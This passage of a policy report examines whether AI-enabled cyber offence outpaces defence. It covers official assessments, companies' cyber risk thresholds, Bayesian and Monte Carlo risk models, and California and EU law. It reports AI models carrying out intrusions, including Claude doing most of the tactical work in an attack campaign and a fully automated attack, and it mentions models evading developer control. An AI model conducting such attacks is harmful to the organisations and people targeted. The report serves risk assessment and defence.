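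Governments are using the models on their own systems too. A British programme called Project DROMOS began as a four-week pilot and grew into a search of live government networks, where it found hundreds of potential security problems, some of them critical. In a smaller exercise, a frontier model found a way for an ordinary user of a computing system to access other people's data. The search cost less than £150 in model use. The problem was a single misconfiguration, but exploiting it took a chain of five steps, and AISI thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

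A flaw can stay open after someone finds it. Suppose a model finds 3,000 flaws that each affect the same number of computers. Software companies patch 2,400 of them, and 70 percent of the affected computers install each patch within a month. By then, defenders have closed 56 percent of the openings. Another 20 percent have no patch, although attackers may not know about them. The remaining 24 percent have a patch that the computer's owner hasn't installed. These are in one way worse off than before, because the patch gives attackers a clue about where the flaw is. The first fully automated attack that Google reported worked by waiting for patches and exploiting the flaws they fixed.

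Record numbers of patches also make more work for the people who install them. If a hospital's technicians can test and install 120 patches a month and 300 arrive, the backlog grows by 180 a month, and they have to guess which ones matter most. So when software companies find more vulnerabilities, their slowest customers can stay exposed for longer.

NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* said in May 2025 that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had "shrunk to days" and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. The report did not give an exact figure for this interval or for how long organisations take to patch. If the interval was three days, a company that patched 20 days after disclosure was exposed for 17 days even before the models of 2026 existed, and those models could add at most three more.

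Fast patching would also fail to prevent many attacks. Most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still used familiar methods, including stolen passwords and tricking employees, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*. Among large organisations, 88 percent of incidents began through a flaw in an internet-facing application, phishing, the misuse of a real account, or a remote access service. A patch can fix the application flaw and sometimes the remote access service, but it can't stop an employee from giving away a password.

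The most important figure for judging defence may be the number of attacks. By September 2026, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November, British officials said that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with the number of known flaws.

### What the official assessments claim

The NCSC's May 2025 assessment expresses probability in fixed terms from a scale that British intelligence analysts share. "Unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 percent, a "realistic possibility" means 40 to 50 percent, and "almost certain" means at least 95 percent.

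The agency considered it almost certain that AI would make intrusions more effective, leading to more frequent and more intense attacks. It expected AI mostly to improve existing methods and to produce few entirely new ones. It also considered it almost certain that a "digital divide" would form between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled attackers and a large proportion that fell behind. This was because it saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027. It saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, assuming defences lagged or stayed as they were.

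The forecast about existing methods has held up well, because every action that Guru and colleagues recorded fitted a known category. The forecast that has held up worst is that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. Google reported an attack in November 2026 in which no human took part in any stage of the intrusion. The NCSC could reply that a noisy system that exploited flaws with published patches was not "advanced". Zero Energy weakens that reply, although it was only a simulation.

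In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the UK and four allies) issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, which Computer Weekly reported. They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence within months. They said AI would improve defence "over time" but was already making threats faster, larger and more sophisticated. So they expected attackers to benefit more for a period, but did not estimate how long it would last.

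In November 2026 the NCSC published another assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which looks ahead to 2028. In its annual review that month, the agency thought it highly likely that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Horne warned of a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. He blamed old weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for years, which attackers could now find and exploit on a far larger scale, and he denied that AI had created new ways to attack. The Berkeley skill threshold would mostly miss this kind of rise in the volume of attacks.

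The same review concluded that "the structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the systems, can monitor and change them, and can decide what normal behaviour looks like. It also warned that this advantage "is not a given". The conclusion seems to conflict with Chismon's claim, about six weeks earlier, that defenders can't use AI as attackers can. Both can be right, because owning a system gives a defender an advantage only if somebody has the authority, money and time to use it.

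The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026 in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Some of its judgements are milder than the title. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The agency judged it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those below the government's security standards, but thought defenders could probably detect such attacks. It advised organisations to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)".

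It also advised that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, which includes the agency's own May 2025 assessment, was probably out of date.

In these documents, officials become more worried and more specific over time. None of the documents claims that attack has already outpaced defence everywhere. They best support a judgement about the gap between organisations. The 2025 assessment forecast this gap directly, and the December post predicts the greatest danger for networks with poor security.

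### The case for the defenders

Defenders have some advantages that the four-step argument leaves out. They can access the most capable models months before most attackers. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three defensive uses for these models: hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response.

The value of early access depends on how soon attackers get a similar model without safeguards. In mid-2026, AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. If that lag held, they would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. The NCSC likewise expects comparable open models during 2027. Defenders might have longer, because AISI warns that the past lag doesn't show whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. But attackers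 don't always have to wait for open models, since they can buy stolen accounts.

A few months of early access helps most those organisations that could already fix their systems quickly. A software company can search its code and publish patches in that time, but a water company can't replace control equipment that it bought twenty years ago.

The strongest argument for the defenders is that developers can find flaws before they release software. A flaw that a company removes before release exposes no one, including the clinic that takes 60 days to install a patch. Fixing flaws at this stage avoids nearly all the slow steps that Chismon described, because there is no live system to break and nobody has to install anything. If companies searched most new software this way, the clinic would become safer each time it replaced an old program, although it might not replace one for years.

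Suppose a program has 200 flaws that current models could find, and its developer uses one of these models to remove 180 of them before release. Attackers then search the released program with an equally good model. They find few or none of the remaining 20 flaws if the two models tend to find the same ones, but about 18 if each model has an independent 90% chance of finding any given flaw. Defenders who search first therefore benefit most when attackers' tools are similar to their own, which is a reason to worry less when a capability spreads. But a much better model six months later might find nearly all of the 20, so the developer has to get access to each new generation before attackers do and search again.

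According to a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, if attackers and defenders had comparable tools for finding software flaws, the advantage would shift to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, operations against physical equipment, and insiders. This seems right, but the shift wouldn't be entirely good for defenders, because an insider with a valid password can get in without exploiting a software flaw.

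Defenders who adopt AI also create new targets. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, devote one chapter of their rapid expert consultation *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) to offensive and defensive capabilities and another to threats that arise from using AI systems. The NCSC's 2025 assessment had already warned that as organisations connect AI to their data and equipment, attackers can target the AI to get into everything it is connected to. A hospital that installs an AI agent to handle its software patches, for example, has to protect the agent as well.

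Britain expects that defence can keep up with attack, and is spending on that basis. It has allocated £70 million to a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Another £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents. Chismon, whose own agency is building Cyber Shield, thinks nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to rely on. Until somebody does, the programmes will probably help more with finding flaws than with stopping attacks in progress.

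### What would count as proof

If attack is outpacing defence, exposure should be rising and attackers should be exploiting it. The best evidence would be a growing number of break-ins within a few days of a patch's release, including at organisations that patch quickly by ordinary standards. A rise in break-ins through flaws that had been public for years would be weaker evidence, because it would mainly show that attackers were reaching neglected systems that had long been vulnerable. For the Berkeley pace threshold, investigators would also have to show that a model caused the change.

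Falling exposure, even as attackers get faster, would be a sign that defence is keeping up. So would diminishing returns in code that models have already searched. If one model finds 500 flaws in a browser, its successor finds 80 and the next finds 10, defenders are using up the supply of flaws. If each new model finds another 500, the patches made in 2026 have barely reduced the danger, however many there were.

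A cyber range with a competent security team on duty would test the structural advantage directly, and AISI has said it will add active defences to its ranges. If the team stops the best model nearly every time, Zero Energy should mainly worry organisations that have no such team. If the model usually completes the attack anyway, owning and monitoring a network is worth much less than the NCSC supposes. Estimating real damage from either result would require further assumptions.

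The lack of an observed surge in attacks doesn't yet show whether attack is outpacing defence. Defenders may have kept up, attackers may be slow to adopt new tools, or attacks may have risen without anyone noticing. Slow adoption becomes a less plausible explanation with each month.

Horne's warning can be tested. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. If the "unprecedented rise" is coming within months, it should show clearly in the figures for the year to August 2027. Total reports could rise just because victims report more, so the number of nationally significant cases is the better guide. If that number doubled and most of the victims had patched promptly, attack would have outpaced defence in the sense that matters most to well-run organisations. If it doubled and nearly all the victims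 were running old, unpatched systems, the gap between organisations would have widened. If it stayed near 80 while models kept improving at the rate AISI has measured, people who expect attack to win would have to explain why such capable tools had had so little effect.

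## Other company thresholds and attempts to quantify them

A developer has to apply its threshold to a finished model using the evidence it already has, before next year's attack figures can show whether defence has kept up. OpenAI's thresholds depend mostly on what a model can do without human help. Other companies use quite different tests, few of which include a number.

### What other thresholds depend on

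Three large developers revised their policies in 2026. Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) in February. Meta replaced an earlier policy with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April, according to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Google released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April. Amazon does not appear to have replaced its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025). Magic, which builds AI for writing software, published its policy in 2024.

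In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues compared the industry's cyber thresholds in their follow-up to the Berkeley proposal. The entries below for Microsoft, Amazon and Magic follow the wording in that comparison, which for Microsoft is from 2025.

| Company | What crosses the threshold | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | A substantial contribution to an attack scenario that ends in large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | What is possible without general-purpose AI |
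| Google | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
| Microsoft | "Meaningful" uplift for attackers of low or medium skill or, at the top level, for well-resourced experts | Available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | "Material" uplift that lets a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their use | Public research and tools |
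| Magic | At least a tenfold cut in an expert's cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure | The expert's cost without the model |

Whether a model crosses a threshold depends on which company's test is used. Alder, the hypothetical model that reliably carries out published techniques, could cross Microsoft's High level by helping beginners run destructive attacks, but it would stay below Amazon's threshold, which requires new vulnerabilities. Rowan, which gives experts ideas they must then develop, could reach Microsoft's top level but would probably also stay below Amazon's threshold, because a moderately skilled attacker couldn't use it.

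Meta's framework starts from three harmful outcomes and works back to the model: cheaper or easier attacks on organisations, automated discovery and exploitation of zero-days in popular software, and fraud on a very large scale. The zero-day outcome covers flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. Fraud does not appear in the other four thresholds.

The 2026 revision also changed which attacks count. Meta's earlier policy, the *Frontier AI Framework*, required a model to "uniquely enable" a scenario. A model now has to contribute substantially, so Meta can't dismiss the danger just because attackers could get similar help elsewhere. One of the routes to Meta's top level still uses the word "uniquely", however. The intrusion scenario used to involve a fully patched network with state-of-the-art protection, but it now involves a network with security typical of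 its kind, such as a hospital network with ordinary hospital security. The intrusion must now also result in large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, but the definitions don't quantify either.

Magic's tenfold reduction is the clearest number in the table, but a model can meet that threshold without making a whole attack much cheaper. If an attack costs $1 million, including $200,000 to find a zero-day, a tenfold saving on the search reduces the total only to $820,000. Magic also counts a model as critical if it gives a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing power, a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. Magic specifies the attacker's skill, time and computing budget, but not the probability of success.

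In the 2023 trial version of its framework, OpenAI also suggested a numerical threshold. A model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key cyber tasks, for instance by cutting a ten-hour job to less than five hours. OpenAI later dropped this test, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why. Attackers using Claude may have exceeded that threshold. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in the GTG-1002 campaign. If people would otherwise have done all that work by hand, Claude cut their time on it by a factor of five to ten. The true factor is smaller because they would have used standard tools for some of the work, but nobody has measured it.

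Some companies had no cyber threshold in January 2026. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk without setting one, and xAI relied on a "basic refusal policy".

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and no company reached 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so immature science explains only part of the low scores. The scores are based on the written frameworks, which may differ from what companies do, and they predate the 2026 revisions.

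### Five faults

Jackson and colleagues found five recurring faults in the industry's cyber thresholds. Later revisions have partly fixed some of them.

The researchers thought companies paid too much attention to novel and spectacular abilities. Their example was Meta's old scenario, the automated takeover of a fully patched network, which they then considered unlikely. A developer watching for that might overlook a model that steadily improved ordinary attacks. The scenario now looks less unlikely, because OpenAI's Astra models did something fairly close to it on an undefended British test range before the end of the year. The researchers' concern is much better supported than their example, since the real campaigns did their damage with known types of technique.

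They also objected to yes-or-no cut-offs, which can class one model as safe and another as dangerous because of a small difference in scores that a second round of testing might reverse. Google tries to reduce this problem with "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn the company before a model reaches the real threshold. Any rule that ends in a decision needs a cut-off, including the probabilistic rules that Jackson and colleagues prefer, but a probability also records how sure the evaluators are.

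Vague qualifiers such as "meaningful" and "material" were another fault, and the 2026 frameworks still rely on "sufficient" and "substantially". Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds by arguing that they leave room for different models and contexts while the understanding of risk is still developing. This flexibility helps honest evaluators handle unforeseen cases, but it is just as useful to a company that wants to justify a release it has already decided on.

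Many thresholds also don't specify whether they apply to the model alone or to the model with a particular kind of user. Suppose a model breaks into 5 percent of hardened targets by itself, 8 percent with a novice directing it and 40 percent with an expert. With a limit of 25 percent, the model would exceed the threshold only if the company tested it with an expert.

The remaining fault, an unclear baseline, has the most serious consequences.

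### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what already exists. A developer can measure it against people working without AI or against the best models already on the market, and the second comparison usually gives a much smaller number. Jackson and colleagues warn that companies that use it can come to treat each increase in danger as acceptable progress, the slippery slope that Raman and colleagues described.

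Google uses both comparisons at different stages. To decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, it compares the model with a world that has no generative AI. To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider what other public models can do. According to the framework, if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing Google's probably adds little risk. A model could therefore cross the threshold and still be released with weaker safeguards than it would otherwise need, because a competitor had already released a similar model with few safeguards.

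Marginal risks don't add up to the total risk. Suppose ten comparable models together add $50 million a year to the damage from cyberattacks. If one developer withdraws its model, most attackers switch to the other nine, and the damage falls by only $1 million. Each of the ten developers can therefore accurately report that its model adds $1 million. Those figures sum to $10 million, leaving $40 million for which no developer is responsible.

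Marginal risk is the right measure for a developer deciding whether withholding one model would protect anyone. It can't show whether the total danger is tolerable, so a developer should publish figures for both. A model might give novices 45 points of uplift over working without AI but only 3 points over the nearest rival, and a reader who saw only the second figure would badly underestimate the danger. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry weaken its standards together.

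A baseline without AI is stable in theory but increasingly hard to observe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson et al.), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that attackers will adopt AI in ways that outsiders can't see, so records of attacks made without it will become scarce. Researchers may then have to compare recruited participants who have a model with others who don't. Even this may not recreate the old baseline, because people who have used AI for years might be worse at working without it than the attackers of 2022 were.

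### How a Bayesian network works

Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks to address these faults. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, each with a set of possible states, and arrows from each variable to the ones it influences. A variable with no incoming arrows has a starting probability for each state. Every other variable has a table with the probability of each of its states, given the states of the variables that influence it.

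A tiny network for phishing might have only two variables: whether AI wrote a message, and whether the recipient clicks on the link. In an experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, 54 percent of recipients clicked on links in messages from an automated AI system, compared with 12 percent for ordinary phishing. Suppose AI writes 20 percent of all phishing messages. The overall click rate is then:

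0.2 × 54% + 0.8 × 12% = 20.4%

If AI's share rose to 80 percent, the click rate would rise to 45.6 percent.

Analysts can also use the network in reverse. Suppose an employee has clicked on a link and investigators want to know whether AI wrote the message. Bayes' rule divides the probability of a click on an AI message by the probability of any click:

P(AI | click) = P(click | AI) × P(AI) / P(click) = 0.54 × 0.2 / 0.204 = 53%

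The probability that AI wrote the message has risen from 20 to 53 percent, although the investigators have learned nothing about the attacker's tools. By updating probabilities in this way, a network can combine incident reports, test results and expert opinion.

The same calculation can include defences. If an email filter stops 90 percent of ordinary phishing messages but only 60 percent of AI-written ones, and AI writes 20 percent of the messages, recipients click on about 5.3 percent of all the messages that attackers send. An analyst can change one probability at a time to see which matters most. Halving AI's share lowers the figure to 3.2 percent. Improving the filter until it stops 90 percent of both kinds lowers it to 2.0 percent, so improving the filter is the better investment if the two cost the same.

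Larger networks have two serious limitations, both of which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge in the workshop report. First, the probability tables grow very quickly. A variable that depends on five others, each with three states, needs a separate set of probabilities for each of 243 combinations, and someone has to find evidence for each set or guess. Second, the arrows can't form a loop, so a standard network can't represent attackers and defenders adapting to each other. This is a problem for the Berkeley pace threshold, which is about that contest. Researchers can repeat the network for successive periods, but that makes it even larger.

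### The phishing case

Jackson and colleagues tried the approach on a modified version of the pace threshold. In the new wording, a model crosses the threshold if it changes attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures and either outpaces defence or shifts the threat landscape rapidly or dramatically. Defence is now "measured in terms of ease of mitigation and ease of incident recovery", which is more specific than the 2025 version. But "dramatically" is as vague as the words Jackson and colleagues criticise in company policies, and they admit that the new threshold keeps some of the old faults.

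They chose phishing because it is common and well documented, then looked for evidence on four variables: how realistic the messages are, how well attackers choose and research their targets, how much of the work they can automate, and how many attacks there are.

The best evidence is about phishing messages. In one experiment, an AI system's messages had a 54 percent click rate, matching those of human experts. A 2022 forecast had predicted that AI would match experts only under optimistic assumptions, and put that level at 30 percent. The experiment also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, recognised 97.25 percent of phishing messages without flagging any legitimate ones.

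The evidence on volume is much weaker. Jackson and colleagues report that the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted 274,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025. That is a fourfold increase, but almost half of the period came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, looked more closely at the years around that release. The working group's count rose gradually until March 2023 and then fell suddenly, which the group attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. The FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing between 2022 and 2023. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails probably wasn't what limited attackers. If the supply of free domains affects phishing much more than help with writing does, a network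 built around message quality could miss the most important variable.

Better writing might even reduce profits in some scams. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite the security researcher Cormac Herley, who argued that scammers make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply.

Jackson and colleagues end with an illustrative network whose final variable is whether an employee opens a malicious email. The network doesn't establish whether any model has crossed the threshold, and opening an email is still several steps away from harm. They conclude that researchers can identify the variables and their links, but that nobody has a standard method for turning test results into probabilities. The example therefore shows how to organise the evidence but leaves the hardest step, estimating those probabilities, unsolved.

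### A threshold in dollars

A finished version could show how increases in separate factors combine. As an invented example, suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year on a group of companies, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for a yearly loss of $20 million. If a new model raised both the number of attempts and the success rate 1.9-fold, there would be 1,900 attempts with a 3.8 percent success rate, and the loss would be $72.2 million. That is 3.6 times the original loss, but a rule triggered by a doubling of either factor would miss it.

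The evaluators aren't certain that the uplift is real. They think there is a 60 percent chance that it is and a 40 percent chance that the model makes no difference. The expected loss is:

0.6 × $72.2 million + 0.4 × $20 million = $51.3 million

If the threshold is an expected loss of $60 million, the model is below it. The evaluators then run a new trial. If the uplift is real, the trial has a 60 percent chance of success, and if it isn't, only a 10 percent chance. The trial succeeds, and Bayes' rule raises their confidence to 90 percent:

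(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.9

New evidence has raised the expected loss to $67.0 million, which puts the model over the threshold even though neither the model nor the attackers have changed. The evaluators could have calculated beforehand that they would have to act once their confidence passed about 77 percent, which would have made the result harder to dispute afterwards.

But this answer depends on treating the 900 extra attempts as equally likely to succeed. If they come from beginners who succeed only 2 percent of the time even with the model's help, they add 18 successes to the 38 from the original 1,000 attempts. The loss is then $56 million, so the model stays below the threshold even if the evaluators are certain about the uplift. According to the workshop report by Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent, which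 is rarely justified. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs of parameters that might be related.

The choice of statistic also matters. In this example, $51.3 million is the weighted average of two possible expected yearly losses, $20 million and $72.2 million. A regulator who cared mainly about bad outcomes might allow no more than a 10 percent chance of losing over $60 million. Under that rule, the model would have failed at the start, when the chance was 60 percent.

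### Nine models of AI misuse

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) was one of the first systematic attempts to estimate real figures of this kind. Jackson and colleagues cite it under the name of Steve Barrett, a co-author. The study includes nine models, each of a different kind of attack, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure.

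Each model estimates annual damage by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm a successful attempt causes. To estimate the probability of success, the researchers divided each attack into steps from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. They first used threat reports, past cases and expert review to estimate each factor for attackers who use little or no AI.

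They then linked the factors to two public tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. Experts estimated what each factor would become if attackers had a model that could solve test tasks of a given difficulty. For one of the nine attacks, nine cybersecurity specialists did this in a Delphi study, in which participants make estimates, discuss disagreements and estimate again. For the other eight, the researchers had language models play the experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

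Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates by repeatedly drawing a random value for each factor from the range an expert considered plausible and multiplying the values together. Thousands of these draws give a spread of possible losses rather than a single figure.

The estimates suggest that the best AI systems of the time increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. A model that could reliably solve every task in both tests would increase it significantly further. AI seemed to help most with three tactics: getting into a system, running malicious code there and causing the final damage.

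No single factor explained the increase. This supports the point of the invented example, that a threshold applied to each factor separately will understate the danger if AI raises several at once. In the models, AI also didn't consistently help beginners more than experts, or the reverse. That is a problem for thresholds that specify the attacker's skill, like Microsoft's and Amazon's, because the group that gains most may depend on the kind of attack.

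Murray and colleagues also estimated "target uplift", the extent to which AI lets attackers target larger, more valuable or better-defended victims. This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring the Berkeley new-target threshold.

### Guesses and precision

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, and their findings support this advice. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the test tasks got harder. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the most capable models, which thresholds are meant to identify.

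The simulated experts estimated probabilities close to those of the human experts, but they tended to predict less uplift and were more confident. Eight of the nine models depend on simulated experts. Using language models to produce hundreds of risk estimates could give figures that look more precise and more reassuring than human judgement would support.

Small uncertainties in individual factors also compound when a model multiplies the factors together. If experts think each of the four factors could plausibly be half or double their best guess, and the errors are independent, the product could plausibly be from about a quarter of the central estimate to four times as much. A central estimate of $60 million would then mean a range of $15 million to $240 million, and it would give little indication of whether the risk exceeded a threshold within that range.

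Better data would narrow the range, but the records are poor. Jackson and colleagues note in the workshop report that vulnerability databases don't usually record whether AI played a part in an attack. Damage estimates also vary a lot between sources. Both problems make it hard to check a risk model against past events. Some of the data may also exaggerate the danger, because many of the reports come from security companies that sell protection against the threats they describe.

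Rare disasters make the average cost of cyberattacks especially hard to estimate, because there are very few past cases and they can dominate the average. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers identify worst cases partly by studying past disasters such as NotPetya, destructive malware that spread worldwide in 2017, and the Morris Worm, which disrupted the early internet in 1988. If a thousand attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $10 billion, the average is about $11 million, and the single disaster accounts for more than 90 percent of it. A small error in the estimated chance of that disaster could double the average, while errors about the other thousand attacks would hardly change it.

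Murray and colleagues reply that publishing numbers lets experts find out exactly where they disagree. This is a good argument, because two evaluators can both write that a model gives "significant" uplift without discovering that one means 20 percent and the other means tenfold. Numbers also help with comparisons, since an error that affects two options equally may not change their ranking. For now, quantitative models are more useful for deciding what to test next or which defence to fund than for deciding whether a particular release is tolerable.

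### What test scores leave out

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, both then at Cisco, warn that test scores don't measure whether attackers adopt an ability or what impact it has when they do.

They list four reasons why attackers might adopt an AI tool: it cuts their costs, lets them attack many targets at once, requires little skill, or helps them avoid detection. The impact then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who couldn't have attacked before.

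Their warning draws on more than a decade of earlier research into adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but an AI system misclassifies them. The paper that started this work has more than 18,000 citations. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found a striking lack of documented cases of criminals using the mathematical versions of these attacks to do harm. Attackers who wanted to fool a camera usually did something simpler, like wearing a mask.

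Lukošiūtė and Swanda also assessed chatbots as assistants for attackers by asking them 100 realistic technical questions. The models were very willing to answer but only moderately accurate. The researchers rated the risk as moderate because the answers gave attackers little practical advantage. The campaigns that used coding agents later in 2025 made that rating out of date.

Their general argument has held up better than their example. It explains why the Indiana researchers found an active market for criminal AI services whose exploits didn't work, and why the hacker who broke into 14 companies with vague prompts could do damage without an especially capable model. A threshold based on scores will give a late warning when adoption runs ahead of ability, and a false alarm when adoption is well behind it.

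The risk model by Murray and colleagues partly answers the objection, because it includes the number of attackers, their attempts and the harm. But experts still had to infer all of these from scores on two tests. That inference works only while more capable AI models score higher. Once two models score 100 percent, as Mythos Preview and its predecessor did on one set of exercises, a risk model that relies on the score gives them the same estimated risk, even if one can find zero-days that the other can't.

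Jackson and colleagues treat how much loss to tolerate as a separate question for society to decide. They point out that the public bears most of the risk from AI-enabled attacks without having chosen it, and has little direct control over the companies that choose to take it.

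## Cyber thresholds in law

Laws in California and the European Union partly govern companies' cyber thresholds, but both leave developers to write the thresholds, and neither sets a maximum level of cyber capability for models. They differ in which harms a developer must consider and in what officials can do if they think its threshold is too weak.

### California's billion-dollar incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

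The act, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Either harm must arise "from a single incident".

The incident must also be one of three kinds. An incident involving a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts if the model gave someone expert-level help. A cyberattack, extortion or theft counts only if the model carried it out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An incident also counts if the model evaded the control of its developer or user.

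This leaves out most of the ways attackers have used AI so far. People approved the main steps of the GTG-1002 campaign, so the cyberattack clause probably wouldn't have covered it, however much damage it did. But the act doesn't define "meaningful", and one of those approvals followed a two-to-ten-minute review after Claude had worked for hours. A court might not regard that as meaningful supervision. The automated attack that Google reported in November 2026 fits the clause much better, although nothing suggests it caused close to $1 billion in damage.

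The act also excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". Because this baseline excludes AI, a developer can't excuse its model's answers by pointing to a rival's chatbot that gives the same ones. This avoids the slippery slope that Raman and colleagues warned about, at least for information.

The billion-dollar figure determines which risks a developer's framework has to address, not which models the developer may release. The developer defines the thresholds that identify a dangerous model, so a company that sets a weak threshold and keeps to it has complied. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft noted that the bill set no particular standards for developers' plans. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish the required documents, misleads the public, fails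 to report a serious incident or breaks its own framework.

### The EU's systemic risk tiers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to public safety, security or society. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, and under its terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the act.

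Signatories to the code must always analyse four risks, including cyber offence. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based largely on the code, describes cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. The risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the impact attackers can achieve. The description doesn't specify a number of deaths or a dollar loss, and it doesn't require the model to act alone.

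Signatories then set clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk and justify them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares companies' policies with the code. For cyber offence, the thresholds are systemic risk tiers. As METR interprets the code, a company has to define each tier by what a model can do, and at least one tier must exceed its current models' abilities. The company's framework also describes the safeguards that each tier requires.

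The requirement to define a tier that models have not yet reached would fix a weakness in OpenAI's framework, which has no level above Critical. Once GPT-6 Astra reached Critical, a signatory in OpenAI's position would have had to define a higher tier, either in the framework or in a separate compliance document.

The company makes the initial decision about whether a risk is acceptable. Signatories base their decisions to develop, release or use a model on that judgement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). The Commission can then challenge them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine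 providers 3%...*

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, so the EU has far more leverage over a large developer than California does. However, models released before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply until 2 August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### Turning the law into tiers

METR's template shows what a measurable cyber tier could look like. METR wrote it from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer and doesn't claim that its safeguards would be sufficient.

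| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Solves half of the attack tasks that take a typical expert 8 hours | Solves half of those that take 40 hours |
| Protection of the weights | Against most malicious attackers | Against sophisticated state attackers |
| Access to advanced cyber functions | Users whose identity the developer has checked | Highly vetted users, with measures such as background checks |
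| Other safeguards | Monitoring, bans, refusals and filters | Real-time monitoring, usage limits and advance warning to government cyber agencies |

At tier 1, the developer could send unidentified users' cyber requests to a weaker model, much as Anthropic later did with Fable 5. At tier 2, the developer would presume that publishing the weights was inappropriate.

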